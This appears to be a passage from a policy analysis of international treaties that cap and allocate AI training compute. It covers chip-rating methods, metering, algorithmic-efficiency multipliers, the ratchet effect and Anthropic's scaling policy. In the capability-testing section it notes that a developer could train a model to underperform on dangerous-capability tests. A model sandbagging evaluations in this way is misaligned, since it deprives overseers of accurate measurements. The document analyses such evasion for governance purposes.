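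They can also point out that nobody knows the dangerous level to within a factor of ten, so the margin for inefficient laboratories is small compared with the uncertainty everyone faces. The same uncertainty supports the opposite complaint, that the ceiling restricts all developers more than past experience can justify. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 350 times the compute the ceiling allows, a run that the 16 unmonitored H100s would need about 700 years to repeat. None of these models destroyed humanity. The drafters reply that a limit has to take effect before the first dangerous model, and that a low one leaves room for algorithms to improve.

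At a ceiling this low, differences in chips hardly affect whether a state can finish a permitted run. At the speeds that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated for clusters of 50,000 chips, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about five hours on Nvidia GB300s and two days on Huawei 950DTs.

### What a common ceiling leaves unequal

A safety-first agreement still raises the question of fairness. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft gives up the American lead in AI, but part of that lead could survive. Companies could keep running models they trained before the agreement, and no one else could legally train an equivalent from scratch if it took more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A state that had better models when it signed could keep that advantage for as long as the agreement lasted, unless it shared them. Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession would remove this advantage,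 but every country would lose the models its businesses already use.

States could also keep their chips in monitored facilities and use them for inference. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The draft has no rule to even out this distribution. The Executive Council could limit the world's yearly chip production, but the draft doesn't specify how states would share the remaining production.

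The restrictions on chip research could also preserve the hardware gap. They would stop Nvidia from designing a faster chip, but they might also stop Huawei from catching up with the chips Nvidia already sells. The draft leaves open whether a Chinese manufacturer could adopt a process already used in Taiwan. Every member of the Executive Council would have to consent to sales of chipmaking equipment, so the United States could block them. Chinese negotiators could reasonably describe this as a permanent export control.

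How much each side would lose also depends on what it wants from AI. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI rather than achieve artificial general intelligence. If so, China's government might lose less from a ban on very large training runs than American companies pursuing general intelligence would. Chinese companies would still lose something, since Kimi K3 is estimated to have taken 24 times as much pre-training compute as the draft would allow.

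### Proposals that divide compute between states

Published plans for dividing compute between states by agreement are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to caps on chip production, none of which is a national quota. This is weak evidence that such plans are rare, because their comparison covers enforcement, not the commitments being enforced. Finke assumes one ceiling for all signatories and suggests raising it in steps as AI becomes safer. Each increase would most help the states with enough chips to use it.

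Some plans would treat groups of states differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for an agreement on secure chips, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, alongside a US-led partnership of allies that would develop the most advanced AI. The nuclear treaty similarly divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

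The clearest attempts to set different limits for different countries have come from the United States alone. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and would have capped chip exports to the middle tier, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. In March 2026, news outlets reported on another draft rule that would have made licences depend on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. According to an analysis from Fudan University, US officials withdrew that draft before formally issuing it. Like the export limits that Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend, these rules were meant to give the United States an advantage, so they offer little guidance on what an equal allocation would look like.

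The reaction to the tiers shows how other governments might respond to unequal quotas. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS criticises the assumption that middle-tier countries need less compute. India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had all based their AI plans on getting more compute. CSIS warned that the rule could push such countries toward an alternative set of AI technology led by China.

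### Equal rights to develop AI

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, regardless of size, strength or social system. This principle clearly conflicts with the American tiers, but it is harder to say whether it supports quotas based on equal computation or equal capability.

An equal right to develop AI could mean that no state faces a lower limit than another, which equal computation satisfies. A state that can't obtain enough chips to reach its limit could object that such a right is of little use to it, and ask for help to reach similar capability. A common ceiling also satisfies the first reading, but a two-member Executive Council would be hard to reconcile with equality regardless of size and strength, even though China would hold one of the seats.

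Other governments have an interest in who decides. All 193 UN member states met at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If they equally shared the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, each state would get about 105,000. That is about as many as one large data centre holds, more than many small states could use and far fewer than OpenAI alone uses.

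China would then get as many chips as Malta, less than a tenth of the 1.12 million that the same count attributes to it. Sharing by population would give China about 3.4 million chips and the United States about 850,000. Equal rights could justify either division, but China would get more than thirty times as many chips under the second.

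## Can a quota be corrected for differences between chips?

An agreement can correct for unequal chips by counting a better chip as more units of the quota. It gives each chip model a hardware coefficient, the number of units that one chip of that model uses. To check its total, a state multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's coefficient and adds the results. If a GB300 counts as 5 units and an Ascend 950DT counts as 1, a quota of 500,000 units allows 100,000 GB300s, 500,000 950DTs or any mixture with the same total.

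The coefficient depends only on the chip. Each GB300 would count as 5 units against a quota and each 950DT as 1, whether the buyer was Chinese or American. The agreement can therefore allow for differences in quality without naming a state. In practice, Chinese laboratories are the main users of Ascend chips, so a dispute over the 950DT's coefficient would also be a dispute over China's quota. The coefficient also does not account for skill, since an owner that achieves 20% utilisation uses as much quota per chip as one that achieves 40%.

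Negotiators could take the coefficients from the chips' specifications or set them by running a test program on each chip model. They could also do without fixed coefficients and meter the operations that chips actually perform.

| Method | What it corrects | What inspectors must see | How an owner can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated performance | Peak performance | The number and model of chips | Buy chips that do more useful work than their rating suggests |
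| Benchmark | Peak performance and typical utilisation | The same, plus a realistic test of each model | Hold back good software until after the test |
| Metering | Peak performance and each owner's own utilisation | What every chip does all year | Run chips off the meter or falsify its readings |

### Rating chips from their specifications

The AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, came close to a rated quota. It allowed each middle-tier country 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the limit as about 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 for a government that aligned its export controls and technology security with those of the United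 States.

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Dividing the quota of 790 million by that figure gives 49,900 chips. The rule applied only to exports that US law covers, but if a treaty set the same quota, dividing it by an Ascend's TPP would give the number of Ascends allowed.

| Chip | TPP | Chips allowed | Chips allowed if only 16-bit speed counted |
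|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 49,900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 14,600 | 21,900 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 98,750 | 98,750–112,000 |

CSIS did the calculation for the GB300 and got 13,192 chips, about 10% fewer than the table gives for the B300. Its result implies a TPP of nearly 60,000 per chip. Even a quota based on specifications would need a rule about whose figures to use.

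CSIS also argued that the cap would shrink as chips improved, to the equivalent of about 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. The cap would allow fewer chips, but their combined peak performance would stay the same. The country would fall behind only relative to others whose compute was still growing, as it would under any fixed quota.

Exemptions weakened the cap more. A buyer could import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without using any of the country's allowance, so thirty buyers could together import more than the allowance. An approved local company could build up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, over six times the basic national cap. A treaty quota would have to count all these chips.

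The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but it was still in the regulations a year later, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it only in November 2026. The replacement rule still measures computing power in TPP. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), in the National Law Review, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Officials count linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings.

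### Why the number format changes the exchange rate

One B300 uses as much of the quota as 6.75 Ascend 950DTs if the quota is measured in TPP, but only as much as 4.5 to 5.1 if it is measured in 16-bit performance. The ratio changes because designers divide chips' circuits among number formats differently.

Many chips work twice as fast when the numbers have half as many bits, so their TPP is about the same in every format. The B300 is an exception because its 4-bit mode is unusually fast, which raises its TPP from 36,000 to 54,000. Nvidia could sell a version without the 4-bit mode. As long as the TPP of its 8-bit mode was no higher than that of its 16-bit mode, a country could then hold 50% more of these chips under the same quota, and a laboratory that trained at 16 bits would lose no performance.

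China's government uses a different number format from either of these to add up the country's computing capacity. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), officials convert every kind of processor to its theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). Operators report every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities check electricity and data-traffic meters. This method suits a national total that has to include ordinary processors as well as AI chips, but it is a poor measure of AI capacity because laboratories mainly train with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers.

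Published totals for AI computing don't always follow that convention. *Computing power is productivity* (Shen, 2026) gives China's total at the end of March 2026 as 1,882 EFLOPS at 16 bits (one EFLOPS is 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s). That equals the peak performance of 1.9 million H100s, near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range, which also includes capacity rented abroad. If the same number referred to 32-bit performance, and the chips were half as fast at 32 bits as at 16, it would represent twice as much hardware. CCPIT (2026), a trade-promotion body, reports an official total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025 but doesn't give a format, so nobody could safely convert that figure into quota units.

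Newer Chinese standards go beyond a single peak figure. An industry standard, YD/T 6693-2026, took effect in June 2026. It sets out indicators for assessing different kinds of processor and connecting them to computing networks, but doesn't specify one reference chip. A national standard, GB/T 47514-2026, followed in November and covers measurements taken while chips are running and ways to convert between chip types. Li and colleagues relied on public summaries of the two standards and had not compared the full texts. Still, if the United States suggested TPP, Chinese negotiators could propose their own methods.

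### Chips designed around the counting rule

Nvidia has already redesigned its products several times to fit US limits. The first controls, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. The United States barred H800 exports to China in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts.

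A quota based only on peak performance would encourage states to choose chips like the H20. According to Li and colleagues' figures, its 16-bit peak is 148 trillion FLOP/s, 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes against 80) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35). Its TPP is only about 2,400, so a quota of 790 million would allow 334,000 H20s, with the same combined peak as 49,900 H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth. A state that wanted to serve many users could do far more inference with the H20s. AMD's MI308X similarly has 18% of the MI300X's arithmetic speed and identical memory.

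Export controls make designers aim just below a threshold, because they can't sell a chip that exceeds it. A quota would affect the design of every chip, since each unit of rated performance would use up some of the buyer's allowance. Chipmakers would add whatever the quota's formula left out, such as memory or faster links, and remove any rated performance that customers didn't use.

Negotiators could respond by adding memory to the formula. Li and colleagues propose a unit that gives arithmetic a weight of 35%, memory bandwidth 25%, memory capacity 20%, links between chips 15% and energy efficiency 5%. The H100 scores 1 by definition and the H20 scores 0.75, so a quota of 50,000 H100s would allow only 67,000 H20s. But the weights are starting values, and Li and colleagues don't claim to have derived them from measurements. Different weights would change how many H20s count as one H100,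 and each state could argue for weights that gave its own chips lower scores.

Commercial traders have faced the same conversion problem. In May 2026, the exchange operator CME and the data firm Silicon Data announced compute futures measured in a unit equal to one H100 running for one hour at 16-bit precision, with preset coefficients for other chips. The later specifications instead had separate contracts for the H100 and the B200, each tied to rental prices for that chip. Separate contracts let the market set the chips' relative value, but a quota has to count both chips toward one total.

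### Testing the chips

A benchmark would capture some of what specifications miss. Inspectors would run the same job on every chip model and set each coefficient by how fast the job ran. The computer industry already has suitable tests, such as MLPerf, which fixes the model, the data and the accuracy a system must reach so that different chips do comparable work.

The coefficient depends heavily on the job used to measure it. Huawei publishes a *Computing Power Test* for its chips, including the 950DT, that multiplies matrices in one number format at a time. In the T-Rex work, large matrix multiplications kept the Ascend 910C's matrix units busy almost all the time, but the full training job did not. A coefficient based on matrix multiplication alone would therefore be close to one based on the chip's rated performance. To measure what a chip contributes to training, inspectors would have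 to train a large model on a large cluster, which is too expensive to do often.

Li and colleagues, who work for the Shanghai company KunlunMeta, compared scores calculated from specifications with the company's own measurements.

| Chip | Score from specifications | Score from measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 |

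About two 910Bs equal one H100 according to their specifications, but KunlunMeta measured the ratio at 1.35, so China could hold about a third fewer 910Bs under the same quota. This conflicts with Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate that Huawei chips fall further behind in training than their ratings suggest. Neither result is conclusive, because KunlunMeta sells the system that its measurements support and has not published the data, while Tech Buzz China and Cunningham modelled their ratios rather than measuring them. Still, benchmarks would not necessarily help the state with the weaker chips, and China might prefer a quota based on specifications.

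### Why a tested coefficient goes out of date

Companies that enter MLPerf want high scores, but a state under a quota wants its own chips to score low, because a chip rated as slow counts for fewer units of the quota. The state could run the test with mediocre software and switch to better software once inspectors had fixed the coefficient.

In the T-Rex work, software changes alone multiplied the useful work of Ascend 910Cs by 2.93. Suppose inspectors tested such a chip before those changes and set its coefficient at 0.1. A quota of 10,000 units would then allow 100,000 chips, which after the changes would do as much work as a quota of 29,300 units was meant to allow. This could happen without cheating, because engineers normally keep improving their software after a chip comes out.

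Repeating the test every year would limit the gain to the months between tests. It would also remove much of the reward for better software, since each improvement would raise the chip's coefficient and reduce the number of chips its owners could keep. States would have a reason to hide improvements until after the next test.

Inspectors could instead count each chip model against the quota at the best performance anyone has achieved with it. An owner would then gain nothing by getting poor results from its own chips. This should work for Nvidia's chips, because laboratories in many countries use them and any of those laboratories could demonstrate a high score. It would be harder for Huawei's Ascend chips, because most of the engineers who could achieve a high score work in China, which would benefit from a low one. The inspectorate would therefore need its own programmers and a cluster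 of Ascends for them to practise on.

The benchmark job also becomes outdated. Amazon once sold cloud computing in a unit defined by a processor from 2006 or 2007, but moved away from it as hardware changed. AI models change faster than hardware, and a benchmark written before sparse attention came into use would have missed one of the least efficient parts of the T-Rex job.

### Separate rates for training and inference

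A GB300 does the work of 8 to 10 Ascend 950DTs in training but only about 3 in inference, so an agreement could count each 950DT against the quota as a ninth of a GB300 when it trains models and as a third when it serves users.

Owners would then want to misreport how they used their chips. With a quota equivalent to 10,000 GB300s, a state could hold 90,000 950DTs if it declared them for training, but only 30,000 if it declared them for inference. If it declared them for training but used them for inference, it could do three times as much inference as the agreement intended.

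Inspectors might detect this from the chips' electricity use. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Gargiulo and Kulp, who recorded the power drawn by Nvidia H200s in 930 five-second samples. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising the work. An improved version of the program detected each one at least 98% of the time, including a form of fine-tuning that the original had detected only 48 to 88% of the time. Power sensors outside the chip don't depend on the owner's software, which could send false readings. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip model, and a government with years to prepare could invent other disguises.

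Reinforcement learning is hard to classify, because its purpose is training but most of the chips' work resembles inference. A hardware coefficient shouldn't depend on the purpose, so the agreement could set it by the type of calculation.

The US rule of November 2026 already treats some chips differently according to use. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For the rest of the rule, suppliers rely on data centres' records of who owns and controls their customers. These records show who rents a chip much better than they show what the renter runs on it.

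### Metering the work

With a meter, inspectors wouldn't need to predict how well a chip will perform. They would count the operations each owner's chips carried out, so idle or badly used chips would use up less of the quota. Li and colleagues cite a study of 155,410 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba, where better scheduling raised the share of chips assigned to jobs from 68 to 93%. Under a hardware quota, Alibaba could do up to 37% more work without using any more of its quota, whereas under a metered quota the extra work would count.

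Chips already contain counters that could supply some of the readings. Agora, a billing system that McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam proposed in 2025, uses them to charge cloud customers for arithmetic, memory traffic and traffic between chips. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed measuring what they call deliverable compute. Their method starts with a chip's score, reduces it for slow links, overheating, faults and competing jobs, and updates the result at least once a minute.

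KunlunMeta tried the system on ten servers in Shanghai that contained several makes of chip. At full capacity, the servers could have delivered about 43,000 units of work in a month, each roughly equal to an hour of work by an H100. The company billed for about 33,000 units, whereas a quota based on ratings would have counted all 43,000.

Li and colleagues designed their safeguards for a market in which owners exaggerate what they supply. The system gives servers surprise tasks often enough that the expected penalty for overclaiming exceeds the profit. It also rejects any bill larger than the servers could physically have earned. Under a quota, owners would want to underreport, and neither safeguard would catch them. A slow answer to a surprise task could come from a weak chip or from one its owner had deliberately slowed. Electricity records would be more useful, because the owner of a data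 centre that drew full power all year could not easily claim that its chips had been idle for half the year.

Inspectors would also have to decide which operations count. When a chip runs short of memory during training, engineers often discard intermediate results and have the chip calculate them again later. If the repeated calculations count, a laboratory whose chips have little memory uses more of its quota to get the same result. If they don't, inspectors need to know enough about each laboratory's training program to tell repeated work from new work.

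## Can a quota be corrected for differences between laboratories' algorithms?

An agreement could correct for algorithms by dividing each holder's quota by its algorithmic multiplier:

quota = target effective compute ÷ multiplier

Measuring a laboratory's multiplier is much harder than rating chips, which inspectors can buy and test themselves. The multiplier depends on the laboratory's staff, code and data, which change from month to month. The laboratory also has a reason to make its multiplier look low, because it would then get more compute.

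### Measuring a multiplier

Inspectors could have every laboratory train a model with its own methods and the same amount of compute, then test the models. To turn the scores into multipliers, they would first train models of several sizes with a public recipe and record how scores rise with compute. If a laboratory's model took 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and scores as well as a public-recipe model that took 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, the laboratory's multiplier is 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, defines effective compute in much the same way. A K-fold increase in effective compute means an improvement equal to what the baseline model would have gained from K times the training compute.

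The test run would take little compute, since 16 H100s can perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. But such a small run would not show the benefit of methods that work best at scale, such as the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Inspectors would also need rules about data, because a laboratory that trained on a stronger model's outputs would benefit from compute not counted in the test.

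To check that nobody exceeded the compute limit, inspectors would have to meter the chips, probably at a site they controlled. An inspector who could also read the laboratory's code might pass its methods to their own state. If inspectors saw only the meter and the score, rivals would learn how far ahead the laboratory was, but not why. Even that could help them, since a result is easier to pursue once someone has achieved it.

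A laboratory could easily do badly on purpose by training with last year's code, leaving out its best data or choosing poor settings. Metering its compute prevents it from scoring higher than its methods allow, but not from scoring lower, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it knew better methods.

The other approach is to compare a laboratory's finished models with the compute it declares for them. Mertens and colleagues did this statistically, using the formula

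multiplier = 10<sup>(score advantage ÷ gain from ten times the compute)</sup>

They measured both a laboratory's advantage and the effect of compute in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose a laboratory's models score 57% where a small developer's models, with the same compute and release period, would score 50%. The laboratory's advantage is 0.28. Across all 809 models in their data, ten times the compute added 0.79, so the advantage is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.3. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47, so the same advantage would be equivalent to multiplying compute by 4.

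The choice of which models to include in the sample can reverse the ranking of two laboratories. Alibaba's Qwen team was estimated to be about three times as efficient as DeepSeek in the full sample, but DeepSeek was nearly six times as efficient as Qwen when the sample was limited to large models from major developers. Neither difference is large compared with its margin of error, but negotiators would still have to choose one of the samples.

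This approach requires a laboratory to declare how much compute each model took, but not to show anyone its code. Companies keep the compute figure secret because it reveals a model's size and cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets outside reviewers criticise the company in public but not disclose a model's architecture, cost or size. Mertens and colleagues had to collect figures for training data by hand from developers' publications.

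A laboratory could lower its apparent efficiency by overstating its compute, for example by counting failed experiments as part of a successful run. Commercial pressure would not prevent this, because customers would abandon a company that deliberately sold weak models but can't see how much compute a model took. The company could sell an excellent model and claim that it took three times as much compute as it did. Inspectors would therefore need their own meter readings. The laboratory could still waste compute to raise the reading, but under a quota on operations, the waste would use up part of its allowance.

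### Why it pays to hide an improvement

Suppose a state may use 100 units of compute a year and has a multiplier of 1. In the first year, it can use 20 units for experiments that will double its efficiency from the second year onward. If inspectors detect the improvement, they halve the state's quota. The table gives the state's effective compute, excluding the experiments.

| What the state does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
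|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Research, and reports the improvement | 80 | 100 | 100 | 280 |
| Research, and hides the improvement | 80 | 200 | 200 | 480 |
| Research, under a quota that ignores efficiency | 80 | 200 | 200 | 480 |

The honest state ends up 20 units worse off than if it had done no research. A state that hides the improvement gets as much as it would have had with no adjustment. If the only consequence of being caught is the halved quota, hiding is never worse than reporting. If inspectors catch half of all cheats before the second year, the penalty would have to be more than 200 units, or two years' quota, for reporting to be the better choice.

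Economists call this the ratchet effect. Joseph Berliner described it in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957). Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after the factory exceeded it, so managers held back output to keep future targets low. Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) models mathematically how a manager weighs a bonus today against harder targets later.

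Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole studied planners who can't commit to ignoring what they learn in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985). Once a factory has shown that it can produce more, the planner is tempted to demand more. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole extended the analysis to regulated companies in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1988). A company that reveals low costs can expect a less generous contract next time.

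A partial remedy is to promise not to adjust the multipliers for several years. British regulators have capped the prices of privatised utilities for several years at a time, and a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review. If an agreement fixed multipliers for five years, the state in the example would get 880 units of effective compute over that period with research and 500 without, even if it reported everything. But the quotas would be badly out of date by the end of the five years.

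An agreement could also correct for only part of the difference, for instance by dividing each quota by the square root of the multiplier. A state that doubled its efficiency would then lose 29% of its quota but still gain 41% in effective compute. A threefold gap between two states would shrink to 1.7-fold. A state would still gain by hiding an improvement, though less than under a full correction.

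Unlike Soviet planners, governments that fear advanced AI may not mind discouraging research. But the adjustment also rewards secret research, and other governments can't prepare for improvements they don't know about.

### How quickly a multiplier goes out of date

Suppose State B's laboratories are a third as efficient as State A's, so the agreement allows B 300 units of compute a year and A 100. If B copies A's methods halfway through the year, it has three times A's effective compute until inspectors measure again. B may have enough time to train a new model, which it can keep after its quota falls.

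B could learn the methods from publications, from researchers who change employers, or by studying a model that A's laboratories have released. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 17 innovations that DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3 model, only 5 of which DeepSeek had developed. Barnett notes that even this share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. B's quota could also become too small if B's measured efficiency depended on distilling A's models and A then cut off access.

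Some advantages may last longer. Mertens and colleagues conclude that part of the efficiency gain is proprietary, so technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. But they had too few models to test whether each developer's multiplier changed over time, so they used a single one for the whole period from late 2022 to early 2025. Their results therefore don't show how long a laboratory keeps its lead.

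More frequent measurement would make quotas reflect laboratories' current algorithms more accurately. It would also shorten the time a laboratory benefits from an improvement before its quota is adjusted, which would strengthen the incentive to hide improvements.

### One state, several laboratories

A state with several laboratories doesn't have one multiplier. Suppose laboratory X has a multiplier of 10 and laboratory Y a multiplier of 1, roughly the gap between Anthropic and xAI in one comparison. Each uses 50 units of compute, so together they have an effective compute of 550 and an average multiplier of 5.5.

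If the target is 550 units of effective compute and the quota is based on the average multiplier, the state gets 100 units. After the measurement, its government could give all 100 to X and raise the state's effective compute to 1,000. To prevent this, negotiators could base the quota on the best laboratory's multiplier, reducing it to 55 units. The state would then reach 550 only if X got the whole quota. If X and Y shared it equally, they would reach about 300. The government would have a strong reason to merge its laboratories or close the weaker ones, and the surviving company would have less competition at home.

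If each laboratory's quota were adjusted separately to give it 275 units of effective compute, X would get 27.5 units of actual compute and Y would get 275. Y, the least efficient laboratory, would have ten times as many chips as X, the most efficient, and X's owners would be unlikely to accept that. They could profit by licensing their methods to Y, whose effective compute would rise from 275 to 2,750 until the next measurement. The agreement would also need a rule for new companies with no models to measure. If it treated them as inefficient, a laboratory could get more compute by moving its researchers into a new company.

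### Would a compute cap slow algorithms by itself?

Negotiators would have less need to correct for algorithms if a cap on compute also held back algorithmic research. To test whether it would, Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, including those inherited from three earlier models. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware.

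Many innovations needed very little compute. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Researchers could still have developed about half of the 36 innovations under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, or under a cap of eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so even under that very strict agreement, researchers could still do a lot of research on small machines. This helps explain why its drafters also wanted to restrict the research itself.

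A tight limit on the size of a cluster could stop some algorithmic research that a quota on operations would barely affect. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers didn't have to train a whole model to check them. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing the data structures used in training a model among many chips, took almost no FLOP but used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

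Excluding innovations that used negligible FLOP, the FLOP used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. A national quota of 2 million H100-equivalents would allow 2,000 clusters of that size, so it would slow research mainly by making researchers compete for chips with large training runs and paying customers.

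Barnett's figures understate the compute the research used. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They also exclude post-training and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have had the same ideas without learning which ones worked in a large model. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, and might look for methods that suit small models.

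Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states. The evidence for this is stronger for inventing methods than for proving that they work at scale. Mertens and colleagues expect that progress in the best models' capabilities could slow considerably if compute stopped growing, because compute has driven most of that progress. Both conclusions can be true, because laboratories could keep improving their algorithms at a steady rate while their best models improved more slowly than before.

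### What happened when Anthropic used effective compute

Anthropic has tried using effective compute as a working rule, but only to decide when its own models needed new safety tests.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin of safety for models that were still growing. A year later the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that staff couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using their techniques, so they relied on observation and rough predictions.

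Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to run a full set of tests once a model's effective compute reached at least four times that of the last fully tested model. It also had to run them after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. The company counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to convert them into effective compute. It planned to track effective compute during pre-training on a mix of relevant data, such as code and science, but called this an open research question and said it might replace the measure.

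Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, the company promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The schedule and the company's judgement have replaced the fourfold trigger.

The idea still appears in a footnote about AI that speeds up AI research. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold. If the rate of progress doubled, two years' growth would happen in one, for an effective scaleup of 81-fold.

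Anthropic could read all its own code, data and training records and still found no satisfactory way to put post-training improvements on the same scale as compute. An international inspectorate would know less. It would also need more precision, because a state would lose half its quota if inspectors overestimated its multiplier by a factor of two, whereas Anthropic would run its tests too early or too late if it misjudged a fourfold increase.

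### Limiting capability instead

An agreement could leave algorithms out of the quota and impose further limits when a model passes a test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's current policy lists several thresholds for such abilities. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses another if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

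The best argument for this approach is that it measures what worries governments. A test of the finished model reflects gains from better algorithms, distillation and post-training, whatever their source, so nobody has to calculate a multiplier. The most advanced state would normally reach the limit first, which would give others time to catch up without a larger quota. Governments also have practice to build on. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

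The main objection is that a test can show that a model has an ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Pistillo and colleagues point out that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's score, and that later techniques can bring out abilities the testers missed. A developer could also train its model to do badly on known tests of dangerous abilities. There is no standard set of tests, so two honest inspectors might reach different conclusions about the same model. Thorough checks require access to the model and its development, which companies have been reluctant to give.

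Anthropic's experience supports the objection. The company found that some of its 2024 tests left out basic ways to get a model to perform at its best, such as having it reason step by step. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi repeats another critic's concern that Anthropic may not trust itself to accurately measure the abilities that might trigger a pause.

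Because tests come only after training, Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use compute as a first filter. The EU's AI Act combines the two differently, letting the European Commission treat a model below the compute threshold like one above it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An international agreement could similarly keep equal compute quotas and use tests to catch models that are more dangerous than their compute suggests. Inspectors would then need to know only whether a model was above or below a threshold on the tests, which takes less precision than calculating a multiplier.

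### Sharing the algorithms

States could also reduce the gap by sharing their methods. If every laboratory had the same recipes, code and data, equal compute would produce much more nearly equal capability. Copying a recipe costs almost nothing compared with building data centres, and a state would not need a larger quota to make up for worse algorithms. Laboratories already share a great deal by publishing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used 12 innovations taken from elsewhere.

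Laboratories using the same recipe would not always get the same results. A recipe written for Nvidia hardware might need a lot of work before it ran well on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The strongest objection is that better methods reduce the compute needed to build dangerous models for everyone who obtains those methods. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on their main test after correction for guessing, which is a modest level. The compute required fell 50-fold over about two years, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. They warn that lower compute requirements also help malicious users, though not necessarily to obtain the most advanced abilities. Governments can't recall a method once it has leaked, even if they can inspect data centres.

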